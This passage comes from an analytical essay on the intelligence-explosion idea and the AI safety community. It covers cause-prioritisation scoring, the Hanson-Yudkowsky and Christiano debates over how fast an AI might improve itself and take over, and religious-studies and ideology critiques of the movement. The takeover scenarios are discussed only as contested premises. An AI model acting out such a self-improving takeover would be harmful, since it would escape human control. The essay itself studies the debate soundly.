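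- **Tractability:** if people doubled the effort, what share of the problem would they solve?
- **Neglectedness:** how little money or labour does the problem get now?

They multiply together to give the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

The last term is why small fields do well. An extra million dollars doubles a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.01% to one that spends ten billion.

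Because the numbers vary so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. Here is an example with invented inputs and the organisation's scoring tables:

| | Risk from AI | A large health problem |
|---|---|---|
| Solving it would | cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point (14) | save 100 million years of healthy life a year (12) |
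| Current spending | $10 million a year (8) | $10 billion a year (2) |
| Doubling the effort would solve | 1% of it (4) | 10% of it (6) |
| Total | 26 | 20 |

The health problem is ten times as tractable, but AI still scores six points higher overall, which makes an extra dollar spent on AI a thousand times as valuable. Real rankings were similar. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours rated risks from AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries in 2016.

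The weak point is the first row. One percentage point might come from a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in time to matter, multiplied by a 10% chance that it would then cause extinction. If we keep everything else the same and change only the result of that multiplication, we get:

| Risk of extinction that the work could remove | AI's total | An extra dollar on AI compared with health |
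|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 | 1,000 times as good |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 100 times as good |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 10 times as good |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 | a tenth as good |

Karnofsky's two figures for the arrival of transformative AI, 10% and 1%, differ by a factor of ten. There is no record of past extinctions by AI that could show whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Participants can fairly reply that AI stays ahead over a wide range of estimates, and that anyone who rejects the conclusion must be quite confident that the risk is tiny. But an error in tractability matters just as much, and 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 and doubling the effort would solve only a ten-thousandth of the problem, AI no longer comes out ahead.

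The score also depends on whom you count. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction saves, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. If each has forty years left, that is a one-time gain of about 3 billion years of life. In the scoring table, this counts the same as saving a billion healthy years every year, which is generous unless future generations count for a lot. 80,000 Hours says openly that its scoring gives future generations that much weight, and that people with other values can use other numbers.

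If the argument persuades donors, the danger becomes less neglected. Asya's team at Coefficient Giving alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Replacing the example's $10 million with that figure reduces AI's lead from 1,000 times to less than 70.

### The debate about speed

Participants never agreed on how fast an explosion would be. In the 2008 blog debate, which MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that asks an investor for money. The company's tools improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor.

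The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users.

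Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. People have improved their tools and methods throughout history, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own design would get better at improving itself, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to future ones. Hanson replied that an AI able to change its own design might not know which changes would help.

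By December Hanson complained that there was not much of an argument to return to. As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. That would require its abilities to double about sixty times, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might need some years to reach the critical point, and that his argument would hold just as well if the explosion lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that people who noticed such an AI after one year might have another year to destroy it.

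The two debated again at Jane Street in 2011, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 in a vote before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 in a vote afterwards, when 20 fewer people took a side.

Yet Hanson said at the start that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that "somebody ought to be working on that chance". He objected to treating Yudkowsky's scenario as the most likely future, and worried that people neglected other possibilities because this one was so "sexy".

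Paul Christiano later became the leading defender of gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so slightly worse AI should arrive first and change the world a great deal. He counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while a world economy that doubles every 25 years grows at less than 3%. Even the "slow" takeoff would therefore be much faster than the industrial revolution.

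In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length in an online chat about how fast AI would take off. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in the brain led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, whereas AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful and so are unlikely to miss a huge, easy improvement. He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

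The disagreement persisted in 2023 and 2024, when an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Four thought a hard takeoff was likely and one thought it was unlikely. David Krueger thought the transition from a mostly normal world to out-of-control superhuman AI could plausibly take less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected it to take between several months and a couple of years.

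### Why gradualists joined anyway

Gradual progress can still be fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but you would not want to try it. The researcher Tom Davidson had estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and a parliament can easily spend that long on one law.

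The second premise also matters less than its fame suggests. Karnofsky thought sudden progress could make misuse and accidents worse, but both are possible without it. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely can still accept the rest of the argument.

The speed of takeoff does affect which work is worth doing. If takeoff is sudden, the theory has to be ready and correct before anyone has a dangerous system to test it on. If it is gradual, researchers can learn from weaker systems and governments will notice the change, so experiments and policy become more valuable. Alexander drew this conclusion from the 2021 debate. This reasoning gave gradualists plenty to do and made it easier for people who disagreed about the central idea to share offices and donors. It also meant that the field could still have good reasons to keep hiring even if it was badly wrong about speed.

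### What the field lost outside the universities

Critics inside the field think it suffered from developing on blogs. Eight of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* called the field too insular, and nine thought it relied too much on abstract arguments. Researchers published much of their work only on LessWrong and a related forum, where it got less peer review than in academic journals.

One of the 17, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, gave an example of what outsiders might have contributed. Safety researchers often assume that there is a set of human values that everyone agrees on. Social scientists would say that norms come from how people treat one another and keep changing. After the pandemic, many signs still told people to wear a mask, though people knew that this was no longer the rule. An AI that had learned only the written rules would think that masks were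 still required.

The speculative idea at the centre of the field also had very few serious opponents. Speaking at Jane Street, Yudkowsky called Hanson, his former co-blogger, the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion by about an order of magnitude, with no obvious second.

The usual reply is that the universities were not interested. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to lead work on safety, but saw little overlap between them and the people already doing it. However, he reported that many strong academics applied when the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015. This suggests that lack of money was a large part of the problem, and that a better-funded field could have worked through universities sooner. The Singularity Institute's early budget was too small to endow a professorship.

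Evan Hubinger, another of the experts, gave a different defense of the early theory. He argued that theory was the best anyone could do without highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he now thinks the best work is all empirical. His argument is a good answer to the complaint about too much theory, but not to the one about too little review, since mathematicians and philosophers routinely review one another's theories.

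### Can a field of believers find that it is not needed?

People who join a field because they think its subject is urgent are unlikely to report that it isn't. Those who change their minds tend to leave, so the next survey of experts doesn't include them. *Big Picture AI Safety* has this problem, as its author admits, because everyone interviewed already took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Four interviewees also thought people in the field defer too much to a few leading thinkers.

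Estimates of how much the field matters come largely from the people who work in it, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no deaths to count. Nobody expects cancer researchers to say that cancer is unimportant either, but death records, which other people can compile, show how many people die of it.

Participants' better answer is to publish their reasoning so that others can attack it. Carlsmith says his team wanted to present Open Philanthropy's views on AI so that a thoughtful person who did not trust the organization could follow them, and then either accept them or show where they were wrong. The team took GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets as its model. It produced long reports on when transformative AI might arrive, how fast it might improve and why it might seek power. Critics can dispute particular numbers in these reports.

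This makes errors easier to find, but only if someone looks for them, and Carlsmith and his colleagues recognised that most of their potential audience would not read the reports in depth. The funder also chose the questions and paid the people who answered them. In 2016 Karnofsky had promised to review the organisation's progress on AI after about a year and reconsider how much senior staff time it should get. By the time Asya described the organisation's work, it had three major teams working on AI risk. The evidence may well have justified that growth, but the growth itself does not show this, because the field would also have grown if its members had been unable to conclude that their concerns were mistaken.

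## Scholars of religion: the singularity as a secular apocalypse

Participants think people took up the idea because the danger is real. Some scholars of religion think it also spread because people in Western countries already knew a similar story. In that story, the world is in a bad state, a great change will soon make life completely different, and a small group already knows it is coming. Scholars call a movement that believes such a story millenarian, after Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation.

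### What counts as millenarian

In an encyclopedia article that later scholars still cite, Talmon (1968), in *Millenarism*, defined the phenomenon as the quest for a salvation that is:

- **total**, so that life becomes perfect and not just better
- **ultimate**, so that nothing can reverse it
- **imminent**
- **this-worldly**, because it happens on earth
- **collective**, because it saves the faithful as a group

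Most such movements expect a catastrophe followed by redemption, though Talmon knew of some that expected only one. They tend to have charismatic leaders, and they divide humanity sharply into followers and everyone else.

Talmon's examples were mostly religious, from the early Christians to the Jehovah's Witnesses. Later scholars also included secular movements. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a British research centre on apocalyptic movements, includes strands of Marxism and groups that expect help from extraterrestrials. It distinguishes catastrophic millenarians, who think the present order has to be destroyed before a better one can replace it, from progressive ones, who work to build the better world themselves. A third type, avertive millenarians, believe that people can prevent the catastrophe if they respond in the right way.

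### What the researchers saw and what they concluded

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the millenarian reading of AI its best-known name, "Apocalyptic AI." In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live there.

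He mainly studied Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both expected people to "upload" their minds by copying them into machines. Moravec thought the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". In their books, evolution guarantees the happy ending, as God does in Revelation. Software copies replace the angelic bodies, and powerful enough computers bring back the dead by simulating them.

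The parallels are close, but most of them depend on mind uploading, which Good's argument doesn't require. A person can expect machines to design better machines without expecting to live forever.

Geraci also tried to find out how far the idea had spread. For a later book with the same title, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) described a visit to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. In a survey that he advertised on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30% of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. He also cited a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, although most of its contributors thought the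 event was far off or impossible. This evidence shows that many technical people had heard of the idea, but much less about how many believed it.

Geraci went further and concluded that the beliefs result from a culture full of Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. His evidence was a comparison with Japan. Shinto attributes spiritual power to objects, including manufactured ones, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories brought in their first robots. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japan, with its different religions, did develop a different way of thinking about robots, but it also differs from the United States in many other ways, and Geraci himself wanted considerably more data.

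One could test his claim by asking whether people who grew up with apocalyptic religion are more likely to expect a singularity. LessWrong's 2016 user survey provides only partial evidence. About 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without religion. We would expect this gap if religious themes outlive religious faith, but we would also expect it in almost any group of young atheists in a country where most families are religious.

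The anthropologist Beth Singler observed transhumanists in person as well as reading their work. In 2016 she attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where attendance peaked at about 60, mostly young white men. One speaker wanted to use technology to phase out suffering in all sentient beings, and told the young academics in the audience not to settle for writing journal articles. When Singler suggested in a discussion group for newcomers that the organisers' search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like religious talk about a deity, they strongly denied it.

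She also followed LessWrong, mostly by reading. There she studied the "Roko's basilisk" affair, named after a user who argued in 2010 that even a benevolent future superintelligence would have reason to punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, while other members pointed out that they had heard the same threat in Sunday school.

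Singler inferred that anxiety underlies both the hope at the conference and the despair on the forum, and that people use both kinds of prophecy to criticise the present and call others to act. The conference speaker fits this interpretation well. The basilisk is weaker evidence about LessWrong as a whole, because one user proposed it and the site's founder shut down the discussion.

Abou Farman, another anthropologist, did long fieldwork on cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology will revive them. In *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) describes how it attracted a small, mixed group of space enthusiasts, biologists, science-fiction readers and computer scientists. Frozen members are legally dead, but their friends hope to see them again. Farman calls this condition "suspended personhood", and secular law has no good way to handle it.

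Farman objects to calling the movement Christianity in disguise, because that leaves out the new technologies, philosophies and kinds of person it has produced. He thinks its speculation grows out of a gap in secular knowledge. Nobody has a convincing account of what consciousness is, so nobody can prove that a computer could not hold a mind. But he also finds that transhumanists depart from ordinary secular humanism by giving the universe a purpose, the growth of intelligence.

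Some transhumanists welcome the comparison with religion. Farman cites the anthropologist Jon Bialecki, who studied Mormons in the movement and found that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme". Both include raising the dead and humans becoming gods.

Jenny Huberman came to the subject through a book on digital immortality, and she first reacted by blurting out, "This is completely crazy!" In *Transhumanism* (2021), she set out to study transhumanists as an anthropologist would study any other people. She worked mainly from their books, websites and published interviews, since some leading figures were hard to reach. She and a colleague also went to two conventions in Texas and interviewed more than forty people, many of them "biohackers" who modify their own bodies.

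Her comparisons are wider than Geraci's. She compares the digital avatars that transhumanists hope to leave behind with the ancestors that other societies honour. She also compares their future world with that of the Ojibwa of North America, since both include powerful non-human persons. She classes transhumanism as a "revitalization movement", a term the anthropologist Anthony Wallace used for organised attempts, in times of social stress, to build a more satisfying culture. By using this term, she doesn't have to decide whether the movement is religious. But Wallace's category also includes early Buddhism and the French Revolution, so placing transhumanism in it doesn't tell us very much.

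Apart from Singler's work on LessWrong, these studies are mainly about transhumanists, many of whom care more about ageing and death than about AI that designs AI. The studies are a better guide to Kurzweil's readers than to the AI safety community.

### Salvation and extinction

Kurzweil fits Talmon's definition very well. He expects a change that is near, complete, permanent, on earth and for everybody. Geraci points out that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. In CenSAMM's terms Kurzweil is a progressive, because he thinks human inventors are bringing about the new world.

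The nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky, who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, also fits the pattern. His later warning fits only in part, because if a superintelligence kills everyone, including those who predicted it, no group is saved and no life is transformed. Talmon allowed for catastrophe without redemption, but it is odd to say that someone who expects only catastrophe is on a quest for salvation.

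"Avertive" is a better description of him, because he thinks people could still prevent the disaster. Redemption hasn't quite disappeared either, since many people who fear AI also think that it would end disease and poverty if it went well. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies the apocalyptic reading directly to AI "doomers" and brings up the many predicted dates for the end of the world that proved wrong.

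This definition of millenarianism would also cover many ordinary public warnings, some of them well supported. Scientists who warn of nuclear war or climate change also describe a reckless present, a disaster within a lifetime and a change of behaviour that could avert it. CenSAMM notes that political writers have used the language of millenarianism to discredit opponents on the right and left as fanatics, and such a loose definition makes that easy to do.

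CenSAMM's account of the avertive type is narrower, because it requires that the right response can also bring collective salvation. A climate scientist who wants to limit warming to two degrees mostly hopes that people can go on living much as they do now, as does someone who only wants AI companies to stop. Someone who wants to build a safe superintelligence to abolish death is hoping for salvation. The last two may work in the same office and sign the same open letter, so it is better to apply "avertive" to particular people than to the whole AI safety community.

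### Probabilities and missed dates

According to Talmon, millenarians assume that history follows a fixed plan that is now nearing completion. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes close to such a plan, but Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI does not. It also makes no sense to fund research into preventing an outcome you think is already settled.

Religious believers do revise their dates. According to Talmon, some movements break up when the predicted day passes and the world carries on. Others go quiet and return, as one in nineteenth-century Andalusia did about every ten years. Others move redemption into the distant future and become established religions. A sceptic could see a similar pattern in the singularity, since Good's date passed in 2000 with little effect on the people who admired his argument.

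How someone revises a forecast is more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within twenty years, spread evenly over the period, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never. If ten years pass without one, 25 of the original 100 percentage points are gone. Of the remaining 75, 25 fall in the next ten years, so the chance of an explosion by the original deadline should now be one in three. A forecaster who still says 50% needs a reason, such as unexpectedly fast progress. Without one, the forecast looks more like Talmon's postponed redemption.

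To find out how many forecasters pass this check, a researcher would have to follow the same people through several failed predictions and see whether they ever changed a predicted date because of evidence they disliked.

### The small coercive groups

Journalists and critics sometimes go beyond "millenarian" and call the rationalist community a cult. Most of the evidence concerns a few small groups at its edges. In the 2025 *Asterisk* magazine essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm. That count suggests dozens of people in total, or at most a few hundred, while more than 3,000 people answered LessWrong's 2016 survey.

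Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with these groups, some of them former partners or family friends. As an insider, Brennan got unusually frank answers, though an outsider might have asked different questions. Brennan found the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

Leverage Research tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its members drew charts of one another's beliefs and motives, sometimes in sessions lasting many hours. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Some of its research groups began to take the term literally, and by the end rival factions were fighting with occult rituals. The people Brennan interviewed did not blame a single leader. They also said that groups with practical goals, such as one that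 launched a cryptocurrency, stayed much more normal.

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan, anarchist transhumanists whom reporters have linked to six deaths. Courts have yet to settle much of what happened. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that the alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, faces federal gun charges. In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted over the fatal shooting of a Border Patrol agent in January 2025. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) described a September hearing as the first in that case for more than a year.

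Brennan thinks that the Zizians' violence came from their beliefs, especially an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murdering a witness seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading a blog, so pressure from a leader does not easily explain his case. But Brennan calls any account of life inside the group speculative, because there are no former members to ask.

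Brennan sees urgency as the connection between the idea of an intelligence explosion and the worst groups, although the idea does not imply a theory of demons or a rule about escalation. If you believe that AI will soon kill everyone unless people make a heroic effort, it is hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, and if you lack the skills for AI research, you may attach yourself to anyone who offers you a part in the effort. Many who joined these groups were also poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families.

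The same urgency could also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he arrived at Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned to program and became less depressed. Brennan thinks the difference was that his housemates helped him acquire real skills, while members of the damaging groups spent their days analysing each other. Long, inward-looking conversations like these are common in the Bay Area, even among people who have never thought about AI. We can't say whether they go wrong more often among rationalists without knowing how often they go wrong elsewhere.

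The wider community doesn't look much like a cult. It has no membership that anyone could take away, and Brennan reports that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. LessWrong's readers also welcomed Karnofsky's criticism of Yudkowsky's institute.

### Whether the resemblance matters

Participants usually reply that a resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether a prediction is true. An engineer who warns a valley that its dam is about to burst tells a story much like Noah's, but the way to find out whether she is right is to inspect the dam.

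Most of the scholars want to explain why people imagine the future in this form and why it appeals to them. Geraci wrote that the promises of apocalyptic AI matter to public debate "whether or not they are plausible", and Huberman gave up trying to show that transhumanists were wrong.

They don't always keep to this. Geraci borrows the term "authentic fake" for transhumanism, meaning a fraudulent set of practices that still functions as a religion by giving people meaning and a community. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he also remarks that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. He may be right, but showing that godlike machines are unlikely requires studying machines, and parallels with Revelation don't help with that.

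If people are drawn to the idea partly by the form of its story, the number of clever people who believe it is weaker evidence than it seems. This doesn't change the strength of Good's argument or of the objections to it. People who reject the idea because it sounds like religion are also judging it by the form of its story, so the same caution applies to them.

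## Critics of ideology and power: whose interests the idea serves

Critics of ideology ask who gains when people believe the story of a singularity, whereas scholars of religion ask why people find it appealing. Many of the people who warn about superintelligence know, fund or work for the people trying to build it, and the critics do not think this is a coincidence.

The best-known version of the criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In a 2024 paper, they asked why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence as the obvious thing to build. They blamed a "bundle" of seven ideologies, which they abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ben Goertzel set out cosmism, the least familiar of the seven, in a 2010 manifesto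 in which he looked forward to people merging with machines, uploading their minds and spreading through the universe.

### The TESCREAL argument

According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They make several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Kind |
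|---|---|
| The seven ideologies grew out of one another, and transhumanism is the root. | Historical |
| The same people and donors turn up in several of them. | Historical |
| Transhumanism descends from eugenics, and eugenicist attitudes survive in the community. | Historical and moral |
| These ideologies are a main reason why companies are trying to build AGI. | Causal |
| Promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help to justify building it. | Causal |
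| It is wrong to build a system with no defined purpose, because nobody can test whether it is safe. | Moral |
| It is wrong to neglect people alive now for the sake of a vast imagined future. | Moral |

The claim that these movements share origins is largely right. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares them to suburbs that have grown into one another, with no clear borders. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the extropian mailing list before they founded their own institutes.

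The overlap is real, but Torres's way of counting inflates it. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, but also calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, so any extropian qualifies. Earlier in the same article, Torres uses the word for someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and far fewer people would meet that definition.

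Funding maps can mislead in the same way. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic account of the 2024 paper, lists a grant of about $5 million from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's xAI. The money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

Transhumanism is linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave it its name and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The first eugenicists wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have none, and California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when new genetic technology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

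Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and people don't hold his eugenics against conservation. That history is more relevant to transhumanists because they kept one of the eugenicists' aims, improving human beings. Most of them would reply that they want people to choose their own improvements, and that eugenics was monstrous because it forced people.

Some of the critics' evidence concerns attitudes today rather than the idea's intellectual ancestry. Torres uncovered a 1990s email to the extropian list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in it but, by Torres's account, did not withdraw the claim. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that leaders had tested a scoring system for members that subtracted points for an IQ below 120. Both examples are troubling and involve influential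 people. Gebru and Torres call such attitudes "pervasive", but we would need a survey to know how common they are.

### Did the ideologies cause the race?

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies just as important. This is plausible for the early years. In 2010 an investor who wanted a dependable return had little reason to back a company that aimed at general AI, so it mattered that a few rich people already took the idea seriously. By 2023, after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, greed was enough to explain the companies' interest. Microsoft and Google would probably have carried on even if every transhumanist had left the industry that year.

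Gebru and Torres also argue that hope and fear about AGI both become reasons to build it. If AGI would end disease and poverty, then someone should build it, and if a badly made AGI would kill everyone, then responsible people should build it before reckless ones do. Bostrom fits this description, since he has said that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

Yudkowsky fits the causal claim badly, because he wants people to stop building AGI. Torres answers that Yudkowsky still shares the dream of a distant future in space. Asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky said there should be enough survivors to rebuild, because then there would still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday". The two men may want the same distant future, but they disagree about whether anyone should build AGI, which is what the causal claim is about.

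In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, Ozy Brennan concedes that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants, human or otherwise, should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

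Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed, as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Political parties are a useful comparison. Their shared belief in liberal democracy helps explain why Americans hold elections, but not how a particular senator will vote on a tax bill.

### The moral claims

Gebru and Torres's claim about testing does not depend on the history of eugenics. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast AGI with systems built for a specific job, which engineers can test by standard methods. Engineers can test a bridge by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry, but they cannot list everything that people might ask of a machine that does everything. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model it advertised for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and other tasks. It withdrew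 the public demo after three days because users had got the model to write authoritative-sounding nonsense.

Companies do test general models for particular dangerous abilities, so "cannot be tested" is too strong. A fairer claim is that companies cannot test these models completely, and many people in AI safety would agree with that.

Torres's other moral objection is mainly to longtermism. Bostrom once supposed a 1% chance that the future would contain 10⁵² digital lives, or an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ lives. The eight billion people alive today are a tiny fraction of that number, and Torres asks what anyone would refuse to do for the sake of such a future.

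Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers generally treat such calculations as paradoxes to solve, and that people who work on AI risk think the danger is fairly likely and fairly near. If they are right, the benefit to people alive today can justify the work without counting future generations. This defence works less well for 80,000 Hours, whose scores depend heavily on future generations.

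Most participants, then, disagree with Torres largely about facts. A factual dispute can help the critics too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

### A public face and an inner core

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, made a narrower accusation and documented it much more thoroughly. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) argued that, from the beginning, effective altruists talked in public about donating to cost-effective charities for the world's poor, while among themselves the movement's leaders and most committed members cared more about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman traces this second agenda to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists.

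Effective altruists used the same vocabulary with the public and within the movement's core, but its meaning changed. To the public, "impartiality" meant that a child in a distant country matters as much as the child next door, while in the core it meant that someone born in a million years matters as much as someone alive now. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, described its outreach as a funnel. Many people came in at the top, usually through concern about poverty, and some of them moved down towards AI.

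Gleiberman followed the community online for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from three forums, and the rest included organisations' web pages, handbooks, tax forms and deleted pages recovered from archives. Some members were remarkably frank:

- In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty, discussed the careers service that became 80,000 Hours. Writing under a pseudonym, this person said it should talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".
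- In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they raised visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot".
- In 2015 Scott Alexander, who supported charities working on AI risk, agreed that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".
- In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising organisation put long-term causes first, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

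Several influential people knew that the public misunderstood their priorities, and found this useful. Some members hated it. Jan Kulveit, who runs a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, said in 2018 that, with some exaggeration, the arrangement felt like "a conspiracy or a church". Brennan complained in 2017 about introductory articles full of poverty examples, written by people who Brennan knew gave only to MIRI.

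The quotations don't show that the concern for poverty was fake. The pseudonymous leader guessed that only 10–15% of ordinary members of Giving What We Can were interested in existential risk, so most of them presumably meant what they said about malaria. One member who joined for the global health charities took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". Gleiberman also prioritized posts by leaders and posts about outreach. That is a sensible way to study a movement's messaging, but it was bound to turn up people discussing how to present themselves, and one can't infer from the selected posts how many leaders saw malaria nets as a way to draw people toward existential risk.

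Some members reply that the ambiguity is in the idea itself. "Do the most good you can" leads to malaria nets if you think nobody can predictably influence the far future, and perhaps to AI safety if you think somebody can. They are right, but this is a reason to tell newcomers about both conclusions. Guides for local groups now advise doing so, to avoid a "bait and switch".

In a second paper, *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) went further and called the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". As evidence, the paper cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes urged his colleagues to give up their libertarian roots and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. It also cites an appeal from the same year in which the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else.

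The connections were also personal. Toby Ord was working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. This undermines the popular story that effective altruists began with malaria nets and only later reasoned their way to AI.

But the Trojan horse comparison implies a planned deception. Hughes wanted better public relations for transhumanism nine years before effective altruism had a name, and his document doesn't show that Ord or anyone else set up poverty charities for that purpose. Ord may have cared about both poverty and transhumanism.

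Gleiberman has "no doubt" that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. Someone can hold a view sincerely and still keep quiet about it because silence helps the cause. Philosophers call a moral doctrine esoteric if following it sometimes means not telling people about it. Jeff Sebo (2024) suggests that effective altruism is "partly esoteric", because people who want to do the most good often have to do so by pursuing other aims.

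### Flattery and distraction

Critics also argue that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. A company that accepts the danger can also present itself as humanity's guardian while it builds the technology it warns about. Gebru and Torres argue that this helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they have already done.

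Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes how industry-leaning institutes and companies reinforce each other. The institutes study hypothetical dangers, their work helps companies spread speculation about what AI will do, and journalists spread it further. Grba complains that existential risk scholars would rather think about AI than about calamities for which there is plenty of data.

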